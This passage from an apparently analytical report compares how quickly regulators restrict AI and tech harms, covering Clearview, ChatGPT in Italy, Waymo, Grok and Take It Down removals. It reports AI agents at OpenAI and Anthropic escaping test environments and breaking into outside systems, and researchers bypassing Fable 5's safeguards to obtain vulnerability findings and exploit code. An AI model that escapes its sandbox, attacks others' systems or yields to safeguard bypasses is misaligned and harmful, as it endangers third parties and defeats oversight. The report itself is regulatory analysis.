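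| Waymo, driverless cars in freeway work zones (California) | by May 2026 | May 2026 | after 18 May 2026 | 11 November 2026 at the latest | none | freeway bar in force in November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, bypassed safeguards (US) | 9 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | none | restriction lifted on 30 June 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, escaped AI agents (EU) | by summer 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026: requests for information | none | none | Commission assessing replies on 6 December 2026 |

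Some of these dates would be later if they marked when the action became public. Italy's data protection authority dated its ChatGPT decision 2 November 2024 but announced it 48 days later, on 20 December, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). California's bar on Waymo took effect on 11 November 2026, 6 days after the 5 November incident that helped prompt it, and became public on 17 November, 12 days after the incident. The table uses the date of the decision or the date it took effect, because that is when the authority acted.

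### First restriction and final sanction

The time to first restriction should be measured from when officials first learn of a harm, but they rarely disclose that date, so the next table uses a public event close to it. If officials knew of the harm before that event, the true interval was longer than the table shows.

| Case | Counted from | To first binding restriction | To sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
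| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | release, 9 June 2026 | 3 days | none |
| ChatGPT | data breach, 20 March 2023 | 10 days | 19 months, later annulled |
| Grok, Malaysia | 25 December 2025, when researchers began sampling its images | 18 days | none known |
| Waymo | first known incidents, 18 May 2026 | up to 177 days | none after 6 months |
| Clearview | press reports, January 2020 | 28 months, then on hold | 28 months, under appeal |
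| Rite Aid | press reports, July 2020 | 41 months | 41 months |
| Grok, UK | regulator's first contact, 5 January 2026 | none in the first 10 days | none in the first 10 days |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI's disclosure, July 2026 | none after more than 4 months | none after more than 4 months |

The restrictions on Fable 5, ChatGPT and Grok in Malaysia all came within three weeks, which is fast enough to matter even for a company that replaces its flagship model every 67 days. The three authorities acted without first completing a case against the company. In the Rite Aid and Clearview cases, by contrast, the authority restricted the conduct at the same time as it imposed the sanction, so people had no binding protection until the investigation ended.

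Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 and never assessed the system's accuracy or bias, according to the privacy group EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023). The FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023) adds that the company used it in hundreds of stores without reasonable procedures to prevent harm to customers. The proposed settlement came at least eleven years after the conduct began. Because Rite Aid was bankrupt, the settlement still needed the bankruptcy court's approval, according to Chain Store Age's *Rite Aid won't use facial recognition* (2023).

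The SEC's first cases over false claims about AI also both restricted and penalized the firms involved. In March 2024 the SEC announced charges against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, along with settlements in which they agreed to pay a combined $400,000. Delphia had been making its claims since 2019. Settling this way avoids years of litigation, but it doesn't help clients who relied on the claims while the SEC was investigating.

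### Clearview AI: five years and no ruling on the merits

Clearview, a US company, uses automated programs to collect pictures of faces from public websites. Its customers can upload a photograph of a stranger and search the resulting database for matches. A newspaper investigation made the practice widely known in January 2020, and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened an inquiry with its Australian counterpart that July.

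In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' images and delete those it had. This was the ICO's first binding restriction on Clearview, but it had no immediate effect because Clearview appealed, and under UK law a company normally doesn't have to obey such an order while its appeal is pending.

In its appeal, Clearview disputed the ICO's findings and argued that the ICO had no jurisdiction over a US company. The tribunal considered jurisdiction first, as the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2025) explains. In October 2023 it decided that Clearview's activities fell within the law's territorial reach but were not the kind of activity the law covers, so the ICO had no power to act.

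Three Upper Tribunal judges reversed this decision on the ICO's appeal two years later, on 6 October 2025 (*The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)*, 2025). Clearview received permission to appeal in December, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
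|---|---|---|
| ICO issues the fine and the order | May 2022 | |
| First tribunal rules that the ICO lacks jurisdiction | October 2023 | 17 months |
| ICO receives permission to appeal | January 2025 | 15 months |
| Upper Tribunal rules that the ICO has jurisdiction | October 2025 | 9 months |
| Clearview receives permission to go to the Court of Appeal | December 2025 | 2 months |

By then, the dispute about who may decide the case had lasted 43 months, longer than the 28 months from the first press reports to the fine. The ICO spent 15 of those 43 months getting permission to appeal. Clifford Chance's *ICO v Clearview AI* (2025) points out that the first tribunal still has to consider the rest of the appeal, including whether Clearview broke the law.

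Some of this delay should benefit later cases. Many AI developers could question how far British data protection law reaches foreign companies that scrape the web, and once the Court of Appeal has answered that question, the ICO shouldn't have to litigate it again from the beginning. But the delay harms the people whose faces are in Clearview's database.

A private lawsuit produced a restriction sooner, though a narrower one. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview in Illinois in May 2020 under a state law on biometric data. Two years later, in the same month as the British fine, Clearview settled and agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses in the United States. Police forces outside Illinois could still buy access, and the settlement did not protect people in Britain. But Clearview had agreed to the settlement, so unlike the ICO's order, it could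 take effect without an appeal.

### ChatGPT in Italy: banned in ten days, fined in nineteen months

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened a case and issued an emergency order ten days later, on 30 March. The order temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and the company responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

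The Garante then set conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI met enough of them to bring ChatGPT back on 28 April, 29 days after the order and less than six weeks after the breach. It published more information about its use of personal data, gave people a way to object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age.

The investigation continued for another 18 months. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not been open enough with users, and had failed to notify the Garante of the March 2023 breach. It also ordered OpenAI to run a public awareness campaign.

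OpenAI challenged the decision. A Rome court suspended the sanction on 21 March 2025, less than five months after the date of the decision, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The same court annulled the sanction on 18 March 2026, almost exactly three years after the breach.

ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court ruled entirely on jurisdiction and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. At the time of the breach, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU and so had no lead authority under the GDPR. While the Garante was investigating, the company set up its European base in Ireland, which made the Irish regulator its lead authority. The court held that the Garante could therefore no longer decide the case.

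PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) treats the ruling as evidence of a structural weakness in European privacy enforcement. A company under investigation can apparently change its regulator by opening an office, and a longer investigation gives it more time to do so. OpenAI had ordinary business reasons to open a European office, so the move may not have been a tactic. The lead-authority rule still causes long delays if a case has to start again in the new country, especially in Ireland, where large inquiries have taken years.

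The emergency order led to changes for users before anyone had proved a violation, and the later annulment of the fine did not undo them. But the case was a poor deterrent. Without the fine, the main consequences for OpenAI were a month without Italian users, some product changes and its legal bills. The court also gave other developers no guidance on whether they may train models on personal data in the same way.

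The Garante's case against Replika, a companion chatbot, began similarly. The authority restricted the app in February 2023 and fined the developer €5 million about two years later. The two cases show that the ten-day response to ChatGPT wasn't unique, though they don't establish a general pattern because both come from one authority.

### Fable 5: restricted in three days, restored in three weeks

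Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defending computer systems against attack.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. A report of this reached the US government, which sent Anthropic an export control directive on 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or a second Anthropic model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

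| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | US government bars foreign nationals; Anthropic announces a suspension for all users |
| 26 June | Government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Government withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

The fullest account of what went wrong comes from Anthropic, which had a stake in the outcome. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, the restriction kept nothing dangerous from attackers, because they could have used another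 model.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company says the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. This change doesn't prove the original danger was serious, because a company whose main product is suspended will accept some inconvenience to get it back.

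The government has given less explanation. When it lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). The word "now" suggests that officials thought the new safeguards had reduced the risk, but it doesn't show how large they thought the risk had been. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the directive was a justified precaution or a false alarm.

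The directive's drawbacks are easier to see. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, more than a quarter of the average time between Anthropic's recent Opus releases. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban covered cyber defenders from international partners, the people Anthropic had meant Mythos 5 to help. The directive applied only to foreigners, but Americans lost access too because it took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality. A deadline of even a few days might have allowed a narrower response, but it would have left the suspected gap open for longer.

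According to Lawfare, this was also the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Lawfare notes that the controls' reach depends on whether they cover, for example, only the model's weights or also the dangerous material it can produce. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, so no court had to settle the question.

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law, but that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. The second claim is plausible if, as Anthropic believes, every model has some narrow weakness of this kind. In that case, an authority that acts quickly, on the first report of a weakness, will often be wrong unless it can tell minor weaknesses from serious ones.

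### Escaped agents and the European Commission

Over the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The European Commission could not use its enforcement powers under the AI Act until 2 August. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, which Euronews first reported on the 14th, about ten weeks after the powers began, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected anyone in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. On 6 December it was still assessing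 the replies. Formal investigations could begin that month or in January, and could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

None of this has limited what either company may do. If the Commission opens a case in January, the investigation lag will begin about six months after OpenAI's disclosure.

The delay may be partly due to doubts about the law. The AI Act exempts research, and both breaches happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who argue that it could, because the breaches could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission has reason to settle its jurisdiction before it imposes anything, because the authorities in the Clearview and ChatGPT cases issued fines and then had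 to defend their right to act. The Italian authority lost its ChatGPT case in court 16 months after its decision, and the British dispute over Clearview was still open after 43 months.

### What companies changed before any ruling

In most of these cases the company changed something before a court or regulator had decided whether it had broken the law.

| Company | What it changed | Apparent prompt | Binding order already in force? |
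|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | switched off facial recognition, July 2020 | a news investigation | no |
| X (Grok) | limited image generation, January 2026 | publicity and regulators in several countries | not in the UK |
| Waymo | paused freeway rides and updated its software, May to July 2026 | incidents and viral videos | unclear |
| OpenAI (Italy) | added privacy information, objections and an age check, April 2023 | temporary ban | yes |
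| Anthropic (Fable 5) | added a classifier, June 2026 | export controls | yes |

OpenAI and Anthropic could each restore their products only after an official lifted an order, so it is fairly clear why they made the changes. The other companies acted under several pressures at once.

The prospect of publicity alone seems to have led Rite Aid to stop using the system. The company said it had stopped after Reuters sent it the findings of an investigation, before they were published and more than three years before the FTC settlement. However, only the FTC could bar the company from starting again.

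The case of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, is harder to interpret. In late December 2025, users were asking it to undress people in photographs. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts from 25 December to 1 January that mentioned Grok. According to Computer Weekly (2026), it found that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 percent of those showed people presenting as women.

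Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Malaysia's nationwide restriction on Grok took effect the same day, according to *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (Daily Sabah, 2026). By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026).

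X changed its product within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, without a binding order in Britain. But the bad publicity, the Malaysian restriction and the British investigation all came in the same two weeks, and any of them might have been decisive. *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, by the law firm RPC, describes two of the changes. X blocked such images in places where they are illegal, and it restricted Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. Blocking by location still leaves people in Britain exposed, because users in other countries can make images of them. Charging for the tools probably reduces their use and makes users easier to identify, but it doesn't prevent the harm. Ofcom welcomed the new measures and kept its investigation open.

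### Waymo's voluntary fix

Waymo's experience shows what can go wrong when an authority relies on the company's own changes. On 18 May 2026, several of its driverless cars entered active construction zones on San Francisco Bay Area freeways. One passenger posted that the car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. Waymo paused its freeway service within days, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

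Waymo's recall was a software update to help its cars recognise and avoid construction zones. At the end of July, the company announced that it was returning to freeways. Barmann (2026) noted in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that nobody had been killed or injured so far.

The fix did not last. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety".

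The bar came 6 days after the Burlingame incident but 177 days after the similar incidents in May, so whether the response was fast depends on the starting point. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesman mentioning "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May incidents. If some of those restrictions were binding, the first binding one came before November but didn't prevent the problem from recurring.

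Waymo's voluntary pause in May ended when the company announced that its software was ready. But the official bar in November will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and the department has set no date for deciding. Waymo responded to the bar by stopping freeway rides in other states too, where the DMV has no authority. Further recalls followed (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

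A quick ban can also create safety risks. Waymo says its cars have 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers do. If that were also true on freeways, a freeway ban would increase the risk to passengers who switched to ordinary cars, although it would reduce the risk to construction workers from Waymo's cars. However, the 82 percent figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways or in work zones.

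### What famous cases leave out

All eight cases are well known and all drew some official response, so they can't show how authorities treat an ordinary AI harm. Suppose news organisations report 1,000 harmful incidents in a year and authorities restrict the product in 40 of them, half within a month and half after about three years. Someone who studied only those 40 would conclude that authorities act within a month half the time, when they do so in only 2 percent of all 1,000 incidents.

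Incident databases could help to correct this, because they collect reports of harm whether or not an official did anything. The best known, the AI Incident Database, has more than a thousand entries, mostly based on news reports. But it is not designed to track official action, and the share of its incidents that drew no official response is unknown. Researchers could estimate that share by picking a few hundred entries at random and searching for each in regulators' announcements and court records. The estimate would still leave out harms that no journalist noticed, and it would count confidential action, such as an unannounced investigation, as no response.

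We also can't tell from the eight cases whether authorities are getting faster, because any slow restrictions on recent harms haven't been imposed yet. Their absence could explain why the recent responses look faster. Three of the quick restrictions date from 2026, if we count Waymo's from the November incidents, while the two slowest cases began before 2021. Five of the eight cases concern harms that became public in about the past year, which also explains why so few have led to a sanction. The SEC and the CFPB have typically needed two or three years just to bring a case.

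The eight cases also overrepresent large companies. Journalists follow these companies closely, and regulators are likely to hear quickly about an incident involving a product with hundreds of millions of users. A clinic's faulty triage software or a landlord's screening tool might harm people for years before anyone connects the complaints. The Rite Aid case comes closest to this kind of harm, because the customers its system misidentified had little chance of discovering why staff were following them, and the system ran for about eight years before the press exposed it.

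## Powers and deadlines that have shortened response times

Authorities have acted fastest where the law lets them restrict a company before deciding the case against it. Deadlines for finishing cases have done less to speed them up, mainly because little happens to an authority that misses one. Faster action also shifts some of the harm from mistakes onto companies that may have done nothing wrong.

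### Restrictions first, objections later

The FCA can impose requirements on a financial firm, such as a ban on taking new customers, without the firm's consent. It does so through a First Supervisory Notice, which can take effect immediately if the FCA reasonably considers that necessary. The firm can then object in writing, and the FCA may keep, change or lift the requirements. The firm can also take the case to the Upper Tribunal, which is independent of the FCA, and ask it to suspend the notice while the case is pending.

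In the year to March 2026, the FCA's interventions team supported 13 actions of this kind, up from 10 the year before. One stopped BeAccount, an electronic money firm, from providing payment services and required it to return its customers' funds. The FCA said BeAccount could not show that it was complying with anti-money-laundering rules. The firm did not challenge the order.

Three firms objected in writing that year. The FCA considered their objections and then issued two further notices, and no firm went to the tribunal. The small number of challenges is only weak evidence that the FCA chose its cases well, because a firm that has had to stop trading may be unable to afford a long dispute, and an innocent firm may find it cheaper to change what the FCA dislikes.

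Firms usually agree to restrictions before the FCA imposes them. The same team supported 124 voluntary outcomes in 2025/26, and the FCA as a whole recorded 369. In one case, an outside review found that a firm was checking its customers poorly, and the firm agreed to take no new clients while it improved. These agreements aren't entirely voluntary, because the firm knows the FCA could impose the same terms. The power therefore has more effect than the 13 imposed actions suggest.

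The FCA doesn't publish how long it takes to get from a first concern to a restriction. But it can impose a restriction of this kind before an investigation ends, and the median operation it closed that year had been open for more than four years.

The power works because a financial firm needs the FCA's permission to do business, and the FCA can change the terms of that permission. California could bar Waymo from its freeways in a similar way, because driverless cars need a state permit. Most AI developers hold no such licence, so an authority that wants to stop one quickly needs either a court order or a statute that allows emergency orders.

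### Asset freezes in US courts

To stop conduct quickly, the FTC and the SEC usually ask a federal judge for an order. If a warning would give the defendant time to hide money or destroy records, the judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the defendant first. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period, or for longer if the defendant agrees. To keep the restrictions after that, the agency has to win a preliminary injunction, which the defendant can argue against.

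The FTC (2026) announced one such order in October, on the same day as its lawsuit against Digital Forensics, a company that sold help to victims of sextortion, which is blackmail with intimate images. The FTC alleges that the company misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A federal court temporarily halted the company's activities before any ruling on that allegation.

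A freeze also keeps money available for victims. Suppose a company has $10 million and spends $250,000 a month more than it earns. If a judgment comes after three years, only $1 million is left. A freeze on the day of the lawsuit could save most of the other $9 million, though it might also put the company out of business.

Asset freezes shorten only the time after an agency decides to act. In the Stanford case, the judge froze the assets as soon as the SEC sued, but by then SEC examiners had suspected fraud for more than eleven years. A freeze also requires a claim for money. Since *AMG Capital*, the FTC can't get refunds under Section 13(b), so a claim under that section alone can't support a freeze.

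Orders that begin quickly can last a long time. In March 2026 the FCA had 43 freezing and restraint orders in place, covering about £66 million, and had obtained eight of them in the previous year. If both numbers are typical, the average order lasts more than five years. Nearly all of these orders are part of criminal cases, so some of the people affected may already have been convicted and owe the money.

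The risk of error is greatest when the judge hears only one side. In July 2023 a federal judge in Utah froze the assets of DEBT Box, a cryptocurrency business, at the SEC's request. The SEC's lawyers had falsely told the court that the defendants were moving money abroad. The judge lifted the freeze that autumn. In 2024 he sanctioned the SEC for abusing its power and ordered it to pay about $1.8 million in legal costs.

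### Why EU interim measures are rare

The European Commission can also impose interim measures in competition cases, but it had not done so for 18 years when, in October 2019, it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying contract terms that encouraged customers to buy only from Broadcom. The order came less than four months after the Commission opened the case, while its competition cases often take years. A year later, the Commission accepted promises from Broadcom and closed the case.

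The legal test explains much of the long gap. The Commission must show that the company appears to have broken the law, and that waiting would risk serious and irreparable damage to competition. It must also give the company formal charges, access to the evidence and a chance to reply before issuing the order. Its staff therefore have to prepare much of the case early, which may delay the main investigation.

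The attempt before Broadcom had also gone badly. In July 2001 the Commission ordered IMS Health to let competitors use its system for organising German drug sales data. The president of the EU's lower court suspended the order the following month, and the Commission withdrew it in 2003.

France's competition authority has used interim measures much more often than the European Commission, under a test that requires serious and immediate harm but not irreparable harm. In April 2020, about five months after publishers complained, it ordered Google to negotiate with them over payment for news. When Google didn't comply properly, the authority fined it €500 million in July 2021. The comparison suggests that the Commission could use its power more often if the law required less proof of lasting damage, although more of its orders would then probably be mistaken.

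### The SEC's 180-day deadline

Since July 2010, the U.S. Code has set a deadline for the last part of an SEC investigation. SEC staff often send a Wells notice, a formal warning that they are likely to recommend charges. They then have 180 days to file a case or tell the head of enforcement that they don't intend to. In a complex case, the head of enforcement can extend the deadline by 180 days, after informing the SEC's chairman. The commissioners can then approve further 180-day extensions as needed.

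The deadline does not cover most of the investigation. If staff investigate for 18 months before sending a Wells notice, those months do not count toward it. Staff who expect to need more time can send the notice later. If they decide not to bring a case, they must tell their own head of enforcement by the deadline, but they do not have to tell the company.

The courts have removed most of the deadline's remaining force. In 2011 the SEC brought a case against the investment adviser Ernest Montford 187 days after his Wells notice, seven days late. Montford had recommended another manager to his clients without telling them that the manager had paid his firm $210,000. He argued that the SEC had lost the right to bring the case by missing its deadline. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2015, almost four years after the case began, because Congress had not said what should happen if the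 SEC was late, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cahill explains D.C. Circuit* (2015).

WilmerHale's *Parties Push to Enforce Statutory Time Limits on SEC Enforcement Actions* notes that the few earlier courts to consider the question had also let late cases proceed, even where the SEC might not have properly obtained an extension. The 2015 court relied partly on a doctrine of deferring to agencies, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. But it also cited older Supreme Court decisions holding that an agency doesn't lose its power just by missing a deadline, so a new challenge would probably fail too.

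Nobody seems to have published a study of whether the deadline made the SEC faster, and the available figures don't suggest that it did. In fiscal year 2018, eight years after the deadline took effect, the SEC filed a smaller share of its first actions within two years of opening a file than it had in any year from 2007 to 2010. The mix of cases had changed by then, so the deadline may have helped a little without reversing the trend.

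Defence lawyers complained in 2026 that cases still stay open after the warning stage. In *Regulation by Delay and the SEC's Unfinished Wells Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the securities lawyer Charles Cannon argues that staff have a reason to keep a doubtful case open, because closing it means giving up the chance to bring charges later and keeping it open has little downside for them. Meanwhile, the company may lose loans, insurance and business partners. Jenkins (2026), in *Enforcement*, adds that the wait can be even harder on individuals, whose careers depend on the outcome.

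The incentive Cannon describes is plausible, but his evidence is thin. His one example is an unnamed investigation into precious metals in retirement accounts, in which staff sent Wells notices in late 2025. If they sent them on 1 December, the 180 days ended on 30 May 2026, about three weeks before his article appeared, and a single extension would have lasted until November. Morgan and Zaccaro (2026), in *The Endless Wells Notice Limbo*, discuss a precious-metals case with Cannon in which subpoenas continued for years after the Wells notice. If that is the same investigation, the two accounts differ on how long the company had been waiting.

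Cannon proposes giving SEC staff 180 days from the company's reply to recommend a case, close the file, or get permission from senior officials to continue, which is close to existing law. His most useful addition would be regular updates to the company, because under the present deadline, the SEC can extend a case without telling the people under investigation.

The SEC's 2026 enforcement manual normally gives a company four weeks to answer a Wells notice. A meeting with senior staff should follow within another four weeks, according to Milbank's *SEC Enforcement Division Revises Its Playbook*. Together, these periods can take up 56 of the 180 days. The company gets a better chance to correct mistakes before the SEC accuses it in public, but the staff have less time to decide.

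### Europe's 15-month limit

The European Union has adopted a more detailed set of deadlines for data protection cases that cross national borders. According to Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation*, the regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026 and will apply to complaints lodged and investigations opened after 2 April 2027.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The authority that received a complaint passes it to the lead authority | 6 weeks from receipt |
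| The lead authority sends the others a summary of the main issues | 3 months after it confirms that it is in charge |
| The other authorities comment on the summary | 4 weeks, or 6 in complex cases |
| The lead authority submits a draft decision in a simple case | 12 months after it confirms that it is in charge |
| The lead authority submits a draft decision in any other case | 15 months after it confirms that it is in charge, plus up to 12 in exceptional cases |

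heise online's *GDPR* describes 15 months as the limit for a whole procedure. The text published by the Council of the European Union promises less, because the period ends with a draft, before any objections from other authorities or appeals by the company.

These limits might change little for the largest companies, judging by Meta's €1.2 billion case. Ireland's regulator took 23 months to produce its draft, including a court-ordered pause, which is eight months over the ordinary limit but four months inside the extended one. Neither limit would have covered the later dispute among authorities or Meta's appeal.

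An authority that misses the deadline can still finish the case, since late steps remain valid. But delay will have two consequences that SEC staff don't face. If a complainant sues an authority for failing to deal with a complaint, the court must take missed deadlines into account. The lead authority can also lose its exclusive control of the case. If it extends the deadline, another authority can tell it that people's rights need protection sooner. If the lead authority misses the extended deadline, the other authority can impose a provisional measure in its own country without having to prove urgency.

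That second consequence could shorten the time before a first restriction, but with a full extension, the other authority would have to wait 27 months before it could rely on the rule. Provisional measures under the GDPR also last no more than three months, so the authority would soon need the Board's help to keep the restriction in place.

The regulation doesn't cover cases within a single country, so the Irish inquiry into a hospital laboratory in Tullamore, which took more than six years to reach a draft, would probably have had no deadline. It also doesn't cover older cases, so the 87 inquiries that Ireland had open at the end of 2025 can continue at their present pace. In cases it does cover, the time the Board takes to settle a dispute about the scope of an investigation doesn't count toward the deadline.

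The extra steps may slow some cases down. In a statement recorded by the Council of the European Union, Estonia supported the regulation's aim but warned that it could complicate proceedings for everyone involved. Companies will have three to six weeks to answer preliminary findings, and authorities will have to exchange comments on the main issues before they write a draft. That exchange could save time if it brings disagreements out early. In the Meta case, the dispute began only after Ireland had finished its draft.

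Nobody will know for some time whether the deadlines shorten response times. A complaint lodged in April 2027 could reach the lead authority in May, which would put the ordinary deadline in August 2028 at the earliest. The Board will have to publish the average duration of finished cases every year. That average will probably be too low at first, because the quickest cases finish first.

### Removal within 48 hours

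The US Take It Down Act lets victims seek removal of intimate images without waiting for an authority to open a case. A person can ask a platform to remove an intimate image of them, real or AI-generated, that was published without their consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Each violation can cost the platform $53,088.

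An experiment on X before the law took effect suggests that a legal duty can make platforms remove images much faster. According to Techopedia, researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images of fictional people in 2024. They reported 25 as breaches of copyright and 25 under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in three weeks.

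The gap is far too large to be due to chance. *What Does It Take to Get Non-Consensual Nudity Removed Online* (Hindi, 2026) describes the finding as evidence that legal pressure matters. US copyright law sets no deadline in hours, but a platform that fails to act promptly on a valid notice can lose its protection from lawsuits over the material. The threat of losing that protection therefore seems to have been enough to prompt removal without a fixed deadline. But the researchers tested only one platform, and most victims of deepfakes can't use copyright because they don't own the image.

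The 48-hour rule took effect on 19 May 2026, and the FTC (2026) opened a complaints website that day. It had already reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties. On 20 May it sent warnings to a dozen unnamed companies without formally deciding that they had broken the law, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC told these companies that its staff had "reason to believe" they were not complying. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still encouraged victims to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline.

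These steps were quick, but they don't show how often platforms meet the deadline. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* called on companies to include the law in their transparency reports, but no compliance figures seem to be public yet. Useful figures would include the number of requests, the share that platforms met within 48 hours, and the share they refused. If a platform ignores the law, the FTC still has to investigate and bring a case, with the delays that involves. The rule may therefore work best on companies that already intend to obey it.

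Some images will also remain online despite the law. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* notes that many circulate in private groups, where victims can't see them, or on sites that are unlikely to cooperate.

The main drawback is that platforms have little reason to check removal requests. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Indicator that the short deadline, large fines and immunity for mistaken removals create a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. Suppose a post is worth $5 to a platform, and the FTC penalises the platform for one in every hundred valid requests it ignores. Ignoring a valid request then costs about $531 on average. The platform is better off removing a post if the request has even a 1 percent chance of being valid, and checking properly would cost more than the post is worth.

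Copyright law offers a safeguard that the Take It Down Act lacks. If a platform removes a post over a copyright claim, the person who posted it can send a counter-notice, and the platform then normally restores the post unless the claimant sues. A similar procedure for intimate images could repeat the harm by restoring a genuine one. A quick review by a person while the image stays offline would avoid that problem.

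### Settlement discounts and automated handling

Authorities also pay companies to save time. The FCA cuts a fine by 30 percent if a firm settles early, and the European Commission takes 10 percent off for companies that settle cartel cases. Whether this is enough depends on what the company would gain from delay. Let d be the discount, r the company's discount rate and L the number of years for which a fight would postpone payment. A company that is certain to lose, and would owe no interest, should settle if

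1 − d < e^(−rL)

| Discount for settling | Delay that cancels it out at a 5% discount rate | At 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 4.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 30% | 7.1 years | 3.6 years |

At the 5 percent rate, if the company also has a one-in-five chance of winning, a 30 percent discount makes settling cheaper only if an appeal would delay payment by less than 2.7 years. Legal costs and bad publicity are further reasons to settle. The Commission's fines also bear interest during an appeal, so a small discount is a stronger incentive to settle in its cases than in Ireland, where Meta's appeal could save it tens of millions of euros a year.

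It is hard to tell how much settlement discounts shorten cases. Companies that settle probably have weaker defences than those that fight, so their cases might have been shorter anyway. Discounts can also lead a company to accept a fine for conduct that a court would have found legal. Each settlement gives courts one fewer chance to clarify the law, which is a drawback when the law is as new as AI law is.

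The most dramatic reduction comes from automation at the FCA, which reports that AI has cut the time to handle simpler cases from up to four hours to about six minutes on average. This compares the longest time before with the average time after, so the typical saving is smaller than it looks. These are also supervisory cases, which don't spend years waiting for witnesses or courts. Even if the tool saved four hours on each of 1,000 cases, the total would be about two years of work for one employee. Staff could spend that time on investigations, but the tool wouldn't by itself make an investigation shorter.

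### Easy cases and wrongful restrictions

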